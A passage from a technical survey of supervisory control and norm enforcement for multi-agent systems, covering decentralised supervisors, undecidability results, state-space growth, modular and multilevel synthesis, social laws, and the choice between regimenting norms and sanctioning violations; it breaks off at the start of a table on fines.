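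Cho and Marcus, in *On Supremal Languages of Classes of Sublanguages that Arise in Supervisor Synthesis*, gave an algorithm that computes the largest controllable and normal sublanguage. For each possible observation, it compares the set of states that legal histories can reach with the set that all histories can reach. If the sets differ, some illegal history produces the same observation as a legal one, and the algorithm deletes the legal histories with that observation. It alternates this step with deleting states from which an uncontrollable event leads out of the legal behaviour. Cho and Marcus prove that it finishes after finitely many rounds.

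### Two supervisors and a reminder

When agents run on different machines, each machine may have its own supervisor, which can see and block only some of the events. The oldest way to combine the supervisors' decisions is to let an event occur only if no supervisor blocks it.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 have each received a question. Their replies, a₁ and a₂, are events that cannot be blocked. Once the first reply has arrived, the system can send a reminder c, which ends the exchange. The rule allows the reminder after one reply but forbids it after both. Each agent has its own supervisor, which sees only that agent's reply, and both supervisors can act on c.

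| History | Supervisor 1 sees | Supervisor 2 sees | Reminder c |
|---|---|---|---|
| no reply yet | nothing | nothing | impossible |
| a₁ | a₁ | nothing | allowed |
| a₂ | nothing | a₂ | allowed |
| a₁ and a₂, in either order | a₁ | a₂ | forbidden |

After both replies, at least one supervisor must veto the reminder. If supervisor 1 does, it must also veto the reminder after a₁ alone, because it observes the same thing in both cases. The same holds for supervisor 2 and a₂. Supervisors with vetoes therefore cannot enforce the rule without also blocking legal reminders, although a single supervisor that observed both replies could.

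Karen Rudie and Wonham gave the general condition in 1992 and called it co-observability. For a prefix-closed K, it requires that whenever an illegal controllable event could follow a legal history, at least one supervisor that can block the event has enough information to do so. A supervisor has enough information if the event is legal after none of the histories that look the same to it. Supervisors with vetoes can achieve exactly K if and only if K is controllable and co-observable.

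Rudie and Willems test the condition for two supervisors with an automaton that follows three legal histories at once. One is the actual history, the second looks the same to supervisor 1, and the third looks the same to supervisor 2. A fourth component tracks the plant. The automaton reaches a special state if some event is illegal after the actual history but legal after both of the others. In the example, this happens with a₁a₂ as the actual history, a₁ and a₂ as the other two, and c as the event. For a plant with m states and a norm with n, the automaton has at most n³m + 1 states. Each further supervisor adds another copy of the norm, so this bound grows exponentially with the number of supervisors.

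If the supervisors in the example can only veto, they must give up one of the two legal reminders. Supervisor 1 can veto c once it has seen a₁, which leaves the reminder possible after a₂ alone, or supervisor 2 can do the reverse. Neither solution permits everything the other does, so again there is no best one. As with one supervisor, a stronger condition restores a best solution. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) extends relative observability to several supervisors and gives an algorithm for the largest language that satisfies the extended condition. But no stronger condition can recover both reminders while the supervisors can only veto.

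### Changing the vote or sending a message

A different voting rule solves the reminder problem completely. Under this rule, the reminder c can occur only if at least one supervisor authorises it. Each supervisor authorises c until its own agent has replied. After only one reply (a₁ or a₂), the other agent's supervisor still authorises the reminder. After both replies, neither supervisor does. Before any reply, both do, which is harmless because the plant cannot send the reminder yet.

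Vetoes work better than authorisation for some rules. If the rule instead forbade c until both agents had replied, vetoes would be enough, because each supervisor would block c until it had seen its own agent's reply. Authorisation would fail, because a supervisor that authorised c after both replies would also authorise it after its own agent's reply alone. The right vote depends on the event, and the architecture that Tae-Sic Yoo and Stéphane Lafortune proposed in 2002 lets a designer use vetoes for some events and authorisation for others. They later added conditional votes, such as "block it if nobody permits it".

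The supervisors can also exchange information. If supervisor 1 sends supervisor 2 one message about a₁, and it arrives before the reminder could go out, supervisor 2 has all the information it needs to veto the reminder after exactly the right histories. Komenda and Masopust point out in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that some decentralised problems cannot be solved without such messages. In *Know Means No*, Ricker and Rudie (2000) propose a way to find where messages are needed. They describe in modal logic what each supervisor can infer from its view, and look for the points at which no supervisor can infer enough to act.

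### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, though some instances may still be easy. In decentralised supervision, small changes to a problem determine whether it is decidable.

Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, first considered observation without control. Several observers each record the events they can see and send their complete records to a central point, which has to determine whether the plant's history was in K. It can do this unless a history in K and a history outside it look the same to every observer. For instance, if one observer sees only a and another sees only b, their records cannot distinguish "ab" from "ba". For regular languages, an algorithm can check whether such a pair exists when there is a single observer, but Tripakis proved that no algorithm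 can do so for two or more. A search will eventually find a pair if there is one, but there is no computable bound on how long it must run before a pair can be ruled out.

Tripakis (2004), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control on regular languages*, and Thistle (2005), in *Undecidability in decentralized supervision*, showed that the corresponding problem for supervisors is also undecidable. Finite automata describe the plant and the norm E, and at least two supervisors with different views have vetoes but cannot exchange messages. The problem is to decide whether supervisors exist that keep the marked behaviour inside E and leave the system nonblocking. It is undecidable even though these supervisors have no central point to report to. Tripakis, in *Decentralized Observation Problems*, explains that in some plants supervisors can communicate indirectly, because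 one can block or permit events that another sees.

The result depends on two features of the problem: the supervisors may achieve any language inside E, and they must be nonblocking. If the designer instead specifies the exact language K, the problem is decidable even with the nonblocking requirement, because it is enough to check that K is controllable and co-observable and that it treats the plant's marked states correctly. Without the nonblocking requirement, supervisors that only have to stay inside a prefix-closed norm can disable every controllable event at all times, and if that does not enforce the norm, no other supervisors can. The problem remains decidable if these supervisors must also preserve a prefix-closed language A. Rudie and Willems describe a procedure that computes the smallest prefix-closed, controllable and co-observable language containing A and checks whether it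 lies inside E.

A designer whose agents have separate supervisors therefore cannot rely on a general tool to find a nonblocking compromise within a norm. The designer can instead propose an exact behaviour and have it checked, or let the supervisors communicate. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) adds messages between supervisors until it obtains a co-observable language. Cabasino, Giua and colleagues studied observers that report to a coordinator. They showed that two restricted forms of Tripakis's observation problem are decidable, and gave an algorithm to compute when the observers must synchronise so that the coordinator detects an illegal history immediately.

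Decidability also depends on the voting rule. Tripakis had shown that the observation problem is decidable if each observer sends a single bit and the central point combines the bits with "and" (vetoes) or "or" (authorisation). In the June preprint *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, Yin (2026) proves that the problem becomes undecidable for two observers if the bits are combined with "exclusive or", which gives 1 when they differ. The same holds for the matching control problem, even when the designer specifies the exact language.

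A variant of the reminder example needs "exclusive or", a way of combining votes in which two votes in favour cancel out. Suppose the system can also send the reminder, c, before any reply, and the rule forbids this. The reminder is then legal only after exactly one reply. Neither vetoes nor authorisation can enforce the rule, but "exclusive or" can. Each supervisor sends 1 once its agent has replied, and the reminder may go out when the bits differ.

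A graph with a point for each view that either supervisor can have shows why the general problem is hard. Every history links one view of supervisor 1 to one view of supervisor 2, and the norm determines whether the bits for those two views must be equal or different. Suitable bits exist unless some closed chain of links contains an odd number of "different" links. The reminder variant has a single closed chain of four links, two of them "different", so it is solvable. In larger plants the chains can be arbitrarily long. Yin uses them to encode a classical undecidable problem, that of deciding whether one word can be turned into another by a given list of replacements. Each replacement becomes a requirement that two bits be equal, and a final link requires the bits for the two words to be different. Suitable bits then exist exactly when the first word cannot be turned into the second.

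Yin's theorem also implies that, under "exclusive or", some instances need observers with unlimited memory. Tripakis had left open whether observers that send one bit ever need it under rules other than "and" and "or". If finite memory were always enough under "exclusive or", one could run two searches in parallel, one through all finite-state observers and one for a chain with an odd number of "different" links. One search would always succeed, so the problem would be decidable, which contradicts Yin's theorem. In practice the agents' memory is limited, and Yin notes that with a fixed bound one can in principle try every possible pair of observers, although this scales badly.

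### Reconstructing unseen actions

These results all concern supervisors that must decide before the next event. A monitor that only has to detect violations can also use later observations. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) presents such a monitor for groups of agents. The monitor infers some of the unobserved actions from the observed ones, without changing the norms or the sensors.

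In their example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. The monitor has the starting positions, which are office a for robot 1, d for robot 2 and e for robot 3. In the first step the cameras record robot 1 moving from a to b but miss the moves of the other two. In the second step they record robot 3 leaving a. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from e to a in the first step, which violated the norm because robot 1 was in a when that step began. Robot 2 could only have moved from d to a or e. Both were occupied at the start of the step, so robot 2 also violated the norm, although the monitor cannot determine which office it entered. A monitor that relied on the observed actions alone would have detected neither violation.

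The full version of the method lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the observations and accepts only the actions that all combinations share. This requires an exponential amount of computation. The approximate version analyses each unobserved agent separately and takes polynomial time. It identifies an action if the agent had only one option, and it reports a violation without naming the action if all the agent's options were forbidden.

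Criado and Such ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each, with up to 250 robots in up to 500 offices and with random corridors, cameras and moves. The table gives the percentage of violations detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Observed actions only | Approximate method: action identified | Approximate method: violation certain, action unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
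| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

The full method was also feasible with at most five robots and ten offices. With cameras on 40% of the corridors, it detected 68% of violations, compared with 32% using observed actions alone. The approximate method did about as well. The gap between the two methods was larger in randomly generated scenarios with several norms and actions that depended on one another. When the monitor had a 40% chance of seeing each action, the full method detected 56% of violations in small groups, compared with 45% for the approximate method and 32% using observed actions alone.

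These gains depend on strong assumptions. The monitor must have a map of which offices the corridors connect and a model of the exact effects of every action, only the agents' actions can change the world, and every agent must act once per step. Because of the last assumption, the monitor can tell when an unseen robot has moved, whereas the projection P removes an unobservable event and leaves no sign that it occurred. The simulated robots also moved at random, so the detection rates were not measured for agents that choose their routes to avoid the cameras.

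The timing also limits how such a monitor can enforce a norm. It identified robot 3's violation only after observing the robot's next move, by which time the robot had already entered the occupied office. The robot could still be sanctioned, but it was too late to prevent the violation through regimentation.

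## Many agents and many rules: the growth of the state space (1988–2025)

Criado and Such's full monitoring method was feasible only for small groups, because each additional robot multiplies the combinations of moves the monitor has to consider. Supervisor synthesis has the same problem, even when the supervisor observes every event.

### How fast the joint model grows

Each user of a single shared resource has three states, so the shuffle product of two users has nine states and that of n users has 3ⁿ. When n is large, the rule that at most one user may be in Use removes most of these states.

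| Users | Joint states | Joint states the rule permits | States of the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 6,144 | 2 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 11,534,336 | 2 |

A synthesis algorithm that lists the joint states must examine each one at least once. At a million states per second, one pass takes a fraction of a second for ten users, about an hour for twenty, and about six and a half years for thirty.

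Synthesis time is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states in the plant, which here is 3ⁿ. The modeller writes down only n automata with three states each, so the running time is exponential in the length of that description. Rules add states in the same way, and ten two-state automata, one for each rule, can combine into an automaton with 1,024 states.

The lock has two states however many users share it, so a supervisor for many agents can have very few states. The difficulty is finding it without building the product of all the agents' state machines. Ramadge and Wonham describe a way to do this for p agents that share no events, each with n states, under a rule of this kind that allows at most k agents in certain designated states at once. The supervisor may change the order in which the agents' events interleave, but not what each agent can do over time. An algorithm can decide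 whether such a supervisor exists, and construct the least restrictive one, in time polynomial in n and p.

This is possible because the agents can be analysed one at a time. For each agent, the designer finds the states from which uncontrollable events alone can lead into a designated state. The supervisor counts the agents that are in those states or in a designated one, and blocks any controllable event that would raise the count above k. If user 2 is the privileged program whose take₂ cannot be blocked, the supervisor counts it from the moment it enters Request. But the method requires the agents to be independent. Ramadge and Wonham report that even a single event shared by the agents rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

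The product also assumes that events occur one at a time, which becomes less realistic as the number of agents grows. Su's *Supervisory Control of Concurrent Discrete-Event Systems* treats events that occur together as one compound event. When both users are waiting, a supervisor can then permit take₁ and take₂ separately but block them from occurring together. Su adapts controllability to compound events and proves that a largest controllable and normal language still exists. Compound events enlarge the alphabet, since s events have 2ˢ − 1 nonempty combinations if any of them can coincide.

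### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for supervisory control design is very unlikely to exist when the plant is made of many concurrent components, or when the norm is made of many rules that must all hold. Rohloff and Lafortune (2002), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Verification of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, describe this as a proof of NP-hardness. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

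*PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems* (2005) later classified the problem more exactly, showing that deciding whether a supervisor exists for a plant made of modules is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Rohloff and Lafortune had already found that many problems of checking a finished supervisor are also PSPACE-complete, even for prefix-closed languages, where blocking is not an issue. They concluded that keeping a system in separate modules may save a great deal of memory but not enough time.

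In their proof, one long string records the run of a computer with a limited memory tape by listing the contents of the tape after every step. Each step changes the tape only near one position, so small automata can check the run, each comparing one group of three neighbouring symbols with the same three positions in the previous listing. Together the automata accept the string only if the whole run is correct, so a question about their joint behaviour is as hard as asking whether the computer accepts its input.

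These results concern the worst case. Gohari and Wonham suggested that researchers respond by studying special cases where the plant or the norm has structure an algorithm can exploit.

### One supervisor per rule

Modular synthesis computes a separate supervisor for each rule and runs the supervisors in parallel, so an event can occur only if none of them blocks it. This avoids combining the state spaces of the rules, but the state spaces of the agents must still be combined. For a plant with m states and two rules with n states each, checking the combined rule for controllability takes on the order of n²m steps, while checking each rule separately takes on the order of nm.

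Supervisors that are nonblocking on their own can block when combined, just as a product of nonblocking automata can be blocking. Suppose a task is complete once two controllable events, a and b, have each occurred exactly once. One rule requires a to come first and the other requires b to come first, so one supervisor permits only the string ab and the other permits only ba. Together they disable both events at the start, and the task cannot be completed.

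This cannot happen if the languages K₁ and K₂ are nonconflicting, which means that K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂ equals the prefix closure of K₁ ∩ K₂. Any history that can be completed under each rule separately can then also be completed in a way that satisfies both. The languages in the example conflict because ε is a prefix of both ab and ba, but no string belongs to both languages.

Ramadge and Wonham prove that if K₁↑ and K₂↑ are nonconflicting, their intersection is the largest controllable sublanguage of K₁ ∩ K₂. The separate supervisors are then exactly as permissive as a single supervisor for both rules. Prefix-closed languages never conflict, so a designer who does not require nonblocking can always use modular synthesis. The two supervisors in the example are correct by that weaker standard, since they prevent everything, including violations.

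No supervisor could satisfy both rules in the example, but rules can also conflict when a single supervisor could satisfy them all. Suppose the agent first chooses between c, which leads to the task with a and b, and d, which completes a different task at once. Each rule's supervisor permits both choices. When the two supervisors run together, the agent gets stuck after c, whereas a single supervisor enforcing both rules would block c and permit d. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, an additional supervisor called a coordinator that resolves the conflict, in this case by blocking c.

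Ramadge and Wonham's survey uses a small factory to show the benefit of modular synthesis. Two machines put parts into a buffer, a third takes them out, and any of the three can break down. The buffer must not overflow, and the third machine must not take a part from an empty buffer. The first two machines must be repaired in the order they broke down, and the third has priority for repair. A single supervisor that enforces all these rules has 96 states and 302 transitions, which Ramadge and Wonham considered too many to print.

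The modular solution has one simple supervisor per rule. The supervisor that prevents overflow, for example, keeps a count of the empty slots minus the feeding machines at work, and stops any more feeding machines from starting when the count is zero. A machine thus reserves a slot when it starts, and releases it if it breaks down and discards its part. Ramadge and Wonham report that the supervisors do not conflict and that together they permit exactly the same behaviour as the 96-state supervisor.

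To check for conflict is to check whether the combined automata are nonblocking. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) reports that this takes polynomial time if the number of automata has a fixed limit. Without a limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete in general, and NP-complete if the automata share exactly one event, such as the tick of a common clock. Practical cases can be much easier than these bounds suggest. Masopust cites work by Malik in which straightforward algorithms checked several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers.

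Some models need neither synthesis nor a conflict check. Goorden and colleagues study plants whose components share no events and whose rules each allow an event only under a certain condition, for example that a motor may start only if a certain sensor is on. They draw a graph with a point for each component and a link for each dependency that a rule creates between two components. If the graph has no cycles and the model meets a few other easily checked conditions, the rules as written form a controllable, nonblocking and maximally permissive supervisor.

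If one component performs a and another performs b, the two conflicting rules become "a needs b to have occurred" and "b needs a to have occurred". These dependencies form a cycle, so the shortcut does not apply. In a larger model, the designer has to run synthesis only for the components and rules in cycles.

### Layers of supervisors

Hierarchical control reduces the model by hiding detail. The designer projects the plant onto a few high-level events and synthesises a supervisor for this smaller model, while lower-level controllers handle the hidden events. If the projection keeps every event that components share, the designer can project each component before combining them, which avoids building the full product.

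The smaller model may not show a dead end. If the model of the purchasing agent without refunds hides deliveries and price rises, an order followed by a payment appears to complete a task, so a high-level supervisor would permit orders. But after a hidden price rise, paying takes the agent over its budget and into a dead end.

The natural observer condition excludes such abstractions. It requires that whenever a task can be completed in the abstraction, every history of the real plant that looks the same in the abstraction can be completed with the same high-level events. Moor, Baier and Wittmann (2013), in *Consistent Abstractions for the Purpose of Supervisory Control*, cite the known result that natural observers can be used for nonblocking control. They also derive alternative conditions under which the supervised system is nonblocking and never runs out of events.

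Multilevel synthesis divides a system into a tree of subsystems without hiding events between the levels. A program counts how many rules involve each pair of components. It groups components that share many rules, divides each group again, and places each rule at a node that contains all the components it mentions. Each node with rules gets its own supervisor, computed from that node's rules and components alone. Together, the supervisors enforce every rule and never disable an uncontrollable event. If the rules are prefix-closed, the supervised system is also nonblocking and maximally permissive. Otherwise the designer has to check it for blocking, as in modular synthesis.

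A component involved in many rules, such as a robot arm that serves several stations, can cause most of the system to be grouped into one large subproblem. Engineers call such a component a bus, after the part of a computer that connects the others. In *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses*, published in December 2025, Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues proposed looking for buses within each group of components as well as in the system as a whole. Their algorithm then moves each bus component's model as far down the tree as possible, next to the rules that involve it.

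They tested this on a production cell with six components and 12 rules, and on a production line with six stations, 28 actuators and 59 sensors. The table gives the number of states under control, summed over all supervisors.

| Method | Production cell | Production line |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor for everything | not reported | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Tree without buses | 18,118 | 50,638 |
| Tree with one global bus | 125,880 | about 260,000 |
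| Tree with local buses | 5,089 | 7,393 |

In the production cell, treating the arm as a global bus made matters worse. The robot that carries the arm also interacts with many components, and one subproblem with 125,516 states remained. Treating the robot as a local bus within that subproblem split it up. On the production line, local buses increased the number of supervisors from 24 to 50. They added a little work in the lower-level subproblems but reduced the largest ones, so the total work fell.

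The sums measure the work of computing the supervisors, not the size of the combined system, which a check for blocking would still have to deal with unless the rules are prefix-closed. The user also sets parameters of the grouping algorithm by hand, and Baubekova and colleagues leave finding the best grouping to future work.

### Storing sets instead of states

Symbolic computation keeps the full product but avoids listing its states one by one. It encodes each state in bits and represents a set of states as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests the bits in a fixed order to determine whether a state is in the set. The graph stores repeated parts only once.

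For twenty users of one resource, two bits encode each user's state. The diagram for the rule tests the users in turn and records only whether any user tested so far is in Use. About 60 nodes therefore represent all 11.5 million permitted states, and the synthesis algorithm can delete a large set of unsafe states in one operation.

For any plant and norm, the result is the same supervisor that the ordinary algorithm would produce. The time and memory needed depend on the size of the diagrams, which stay small only if the sets of states are regular enough and the bits are in a suitable order. In the worst case, a diagram grows exponentially with the number of bits.

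### A controller for each agent

Even when a single supervisor can be computed, a designer may prefer to give each agent its own controller. Supervisor localisation derives these controllers from the single maximally permissive supervisor. Each controller decides only about its own agent's controllable events. To build it, the method merges supervisor states that never require opposite decisions about those events, provided that the states that follow can be merged too. With two users of a resource, user 1's controller needs only two states, one for when user 2 is in Use and one for when it is not.

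Cai and Wonham (2013), in *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems based on State Tree Structures*, prove that the controllers together behave exactly like the single supervisor. They use state tree structures to organise the states of a large system in a hierarchy, and binary decision diagrams to speed up the computation. They demonstrate the method on a model of a complex semiconductor manufacturing system.

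Agents still need to communicate after localisation, because each controller has to observe the events of other agents that affect its decisions. User 1's controller, for example, must learn of take₂ and release₂. Localisation also starts from the single supervisor, which may be too large to compute. *Supervisor Localization for Large-Scale Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Zhang and Cai, 2017) handles this case by first computing a set of smaller supervisors and coordinators and then localising each of them. Its example is a group of automated vehicles that serve a manufacturing cell.

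### Groups of identical agents

If many agents are copies of one another, the number of agents can be removed from the computation altogether. Liu, Cai and Li (2017), in *On Scalable Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems*, illustrate this with a factory in which three input machines put parts into a buffer with two slots and two output machines take them out. Their method has four steps:

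1. Relabel the events so that they no longer show which machine in a group acted. "Machine 1 starts" and "machine 2 starts" both become "an input machine starts".
2. Choose how many machines in each group may work at the same time, for example two input machines and one output machine, and build the relabelled model of only that many.
3. Relabel the rule and synthesise a supervisor for the small model.
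4. In that supervisor, replace each relabelled event with all the original events it stands for.

The supervisor has the same number of states whether there are three input machines or three hundred. Nobody has to recompute it if a machine fails or the factory adds another.

The method requires that every agent be nonblocking on its own, that agents share no events, and that the rule treat all agents in a group alike. A rule that users must take a resource in the order in which they asked for it does not qualify, because the relabelled events do not show who asked first. The method also requires a supervisor that works when each group has only one agent.

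Finally, the small model must not leave out any uncontrollable event that the full group could produce at that point. Liu and colleagues prove that testing this on two agents from each group is enough. The test fails, for instance, if the agents' first event is uncontrollable, because another agent could then start on its own when every agent in the small model is already at work.

The supervisor is nonblocking but may be stricter than necessary. With the numbers chosen above, it never lets more than two input machines work at once. For a buffer with b slots, and at least b machines in each group, allowing b machines per group to work at once makes the supervisor maximally permissive. In general, the condition that Liu and colleagues give for maximal permissiveness requires computing the single supervisor for all the agents, which the method was meant to avoid.

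Earlier methods based on symmetry allowed agents to share events, but the models they produced grew with the number of agents, exponentially in the worst case. *Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems with Partial Observation* (Liu, Komenda and Li, 2021) extends the relabelling method to supervisors that cannot observe some events, and gives conditions under which the result is safe and maximally permissive.

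### Case studies and industrial use

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from case studies. Baubekova and colleagues studied a physical production line that Festo Didactic built to train technicians. The line has industrial-type motors, cylinders and sensors, but its drilling station only simulates drilling. They compared the sizes of supervisors computed from a model of the line, but did not test the supervisors in production.

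Infrastructure applications are closer to practical use. Rijkswaterstaat, the executive agency of the Dutch infrastructure ministry, funded the 2025 study. Goorden and colleagues tested their dependency graphs on a production line and a road tunnel, and obtained supervisors where state-of-the-art synthesis algorithms fail. When they applied several existing methods directly to full models of earlier infrastructure projects, synthesis ran out of memory if they chose the wrong algorithm. The supervisors from those projects were intended for real control hardware.

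Goorden and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2020 that the theory was still not widely accepted in industry after 30 years of research. They think engineers' confidence in the computed supervisor is crucial. Engineers of safety-critical systems already tend to write rules in the "event needs condition" form. If the dependency graph has no cycles, they can know in advance that synthesis will add no restrictions beyond their own rules.

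## Social laws: preventing violations or punishing them (1992–2017)

One organisation usually decides how every component of a road tunnel or production line behaves. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs act in a shared environment, often study agents that different people have written for different purposes. They came to the problem of restricting agents separately from control theorists, and much of their debate is about whether a designer should make violations impossible or punish them.

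### Laws fixed in advance

In the early 1990s, a Stanford University project planned to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building and let members of the department program them individually. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, used the project to explain why two obvious approaches fail. A single programmer for all the robots would have to consider every possible interaction and reprogram the robots whenever one joined or left. If department members programmed the robots without constraints, the robots might have to negotiate or appeal to a central arbiter at every step.

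Their alternative is a social law, a restriction on the agents' actions that designers fix in advance and every programmer obeys. If all robots keep to the right of a path, for example, no two can collide head-on, and they don't need to negotiate or consult an arbiter. The law rules out some of each programmer's plans, but it lets each programmer rely on how the other robots will behave.

A law also has to be useful, since a ban on all movement would prevent collisions but keep agents from reaching their goals. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) calls a law useful if, for every goal an agent may receive, the agent has a lawful plan that reaches the goal whatever lawful actions the other agents take.

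Shoham and Tennenholtz's main example is a square grid with n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is, and two robots collide if they occupy the same point. The robots receive destinations at random times. The first traffic law suits robots that cannot sense each other. It requires all robots to move constantly along one closed path that snakes through every point of the grid. They never collide, and each reaches any destination within O(n²) steps. The law is useful, but it leaves the programmers nothing to decide, and a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a neighbouring point.

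The second law requires robots that can detect others one point away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way roads over the original grid, with alternate rows running right and left and alternate columns running down and up. The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first, and robots on columns have priority in a tie. A more complicated rule governs movement inside the blocks between the roads. Robots that follow this law can plan near-shortest routes without collisions or deadlocks. Simpler rules often fail. For instance, if every robot gives way to the one on its right, four robots that meet at a junction will wait for each other forever.

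Usefulness resembles the nonblocking requirement, since both exclude restrictions that achieve safety by stopping everything. But a system is nonblocking if some continuation leads to a marked state, and that continuation may depend on what other agents choose to do. Ramadge and Wonham's maze is nonblocking under its supervisor, yet a mouse whose goal is to reach room 3 has no plan that guarantees success, because the cat may never go home. A useful law would have to give the mouse such a plan. However, usefulness is defined on the assumption that all agents obey the law, which a supervisor does not require.

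Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992), in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, asked whether a computer could derive a useful law from a description of the agents' abilities and possible goals. They showed that the problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely to exist, and identified the exact conditions on their model under which it can be solved in polynomial time. Galimullin and Kuijer, in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, found that synthesis is still NP-complete when the conditions in a law can be any formula of alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can achieve no matter what the others do.

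By contrast, supervisor synthesis takes polynomial time in the number of states when the supervisor sees every event. The algorithm deletes only states that are unsafe under every correct supervisor, whereas the designer of a social law must choose between alternatives. Keeping right and keeping left are both useful laws, but a law that permits everything either of them permits allows head-on collisions. So there is no single most permissive law, just as there may be no best supervisor under partial observation. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz instead look for a minimal law, a useful one that imposes as few constraints as possible, to leave agents the most flexibility if their abilities or goals change. Several laws can be minimal, since nothing favours the right side of the path over the left.

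All these guarantees depend on every programmer obeying the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later studied stable social laws, which make it irrational for an agent to deviate. A designer who cannot count on obedience or stability has to add a mechanism that makes agents comply.

### The norm implementation problem

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the choice of a norm from the task of making agents comply with it, which they call the norm implementation problem. They represent a norm by formulas such as

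pre → [a]viol,

which means that if the condition "pre" holds, action a leads to a violation state. In their example, a robotic arm can move a block while other blocks are stacked on top of it, and the designer counts this as a violation. An implementation is a change to the model that keeps agents out of violation states. Regimentation removes the transitions that lead there, while a sanction makes them irrational to take.

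A designer can remove a transition only if they can block the action. Grossi and colleagues use returning library books on time as an example of a norm that nobody can regiment, or make impossible to violate. In supervisory control terms, a library can refuse to lend a book, but it cannot make the borrower return it or stop the deadline from arriving. A supervisor could therefore prevent late returns only by lending nothing.

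Grossi and colleagues also propose "retarded preconditions", under which the system checks whether an action was allowed after seeing its effect, and undoes it if it was not. Suppose a rule forbids throwing a six. Nobody can control how a die lands, so ordinary regimentation would have to forbid throwing it at all. With retarded preconditions, agents can throw the die and the system reverses only the sixes, as a database reverses an update that conflicts with another. This adds a way to recover, like the refund in the purchasing agent example, so the system can permit actions it would otherwise have to block, but only if their effects are reversible.

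### The case for making violations impossible

A station operator can stop people from travelling without a ticket by installing gates or by fining those it catches. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, gives these as the standard examples of regimentation and sanctions, respectively. A gate works equally well on all travellers, so the operator does not need to know what they want, whether they understand the rule or how they would respond to a fine.

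This independence from motives matters most when a violation causes harm that no later payment can repair, or when the violator can leave before being sanctioned. It also matters when agents ignore sanctions. Dastani and colleagues do not assume that their agents can reason about norms, and a fine cannot deter an agent that never considers it. Grossi and colleagues add that regimentation makes a system more predictable and protects it from agents' mistakes. With a supervisor, a proof provides that certainty for every history in the model, whatever the agents' goals.

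Regimentation has also been used in practice. Dastani and colleagues describe AMELI, a platform for running "electronic institutions" in which software agents interact under explicit rules. Agents on the platform cannot violate a norm, because they can take only the actions the rules allow.

### The case for norms that agents can break

Dastani and colleagues object that regimentation drastically reduces agents' autonomy. In a software system, autonomy is valuable mainly because an agent may know something the designer did not. Grossi and colleagues point out that the people who write norms also make mistakes and cannot foresee all circumstances. If agents can break a norm, they can respond to an emergency, as when a person without a ticket has to enter the platform to pull somebody off the track. A designer can write foreseeable emergencies into the norm as exceptions, so this argument applies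 only to those nobody anticipated. Another drawback of regimentation is that gates check everybody and can cause queues.

Norms may also conflict, and when they do, a supervisor that prevents all violations can bring an agent to a halt. If violations carry penalties instead, the agent can break the norm with the smaller penalty and finish its task. But the agent then decides which norm matters more, based on the size of the penalties.

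Another argument concerns open systems, where agents may come and go freely and the operator did not design them. In *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, Testerink (2017) gives the example of a road with autonomous vehicles from companies that are unlikely to share their code. The road's operator can send each vehicle a speed limit, but the vehicle may ignore it. In their survey *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith go further and say that regimentation is not applicable in open systems, so monitoring becomes essential. This seems too general, because an operator that controls the relevant actions can regiment a norm without knowing the agents. For example, a ticket gate can stop travellers who are unknown to the station's staff, and a file server can refuse a command from an unknown program.

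Contrary-to-duty obligations arise only when an agent has broken another duty. A borrower who returns a book late ought to pay a penalty, although ideally nobody would have to. The duty to pay would never apply in a system that could prevent late returns. Otherwise, the designer needs to distinguish late borrowers who pay from those who do not. The language of histories without late returns cannot make this distinction because it excludes both cases.

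The designer can represent the difference with two languages. The smaller one contains the histories in which nobody returns a book late. The larger one also contains histories with late returns, provided that no late borrower takes out another book before paying. A supervisor can enforce the smaller language only by lending nothing, but it can enforce the larger one by refusing new loans to late borrowers until they have paid. The designer can thus combine a violable norm with a regimented rule about what happens after a violation.

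### When a sanction changes behaviour

In Grossi and colleagues' initial model, the agent gets a payoff of 1 if it violates the norm and 0 if it complies, so a rational agent violates it. A fine changes the agent's choice only if it reduces the payoff from violating to less than the payoff from complying. The table shows the outcome for several illustrative fines.

| Response to a violation | Payoff for complying | Expected payoff for violating | Rational choice |
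|---|---|---|---|
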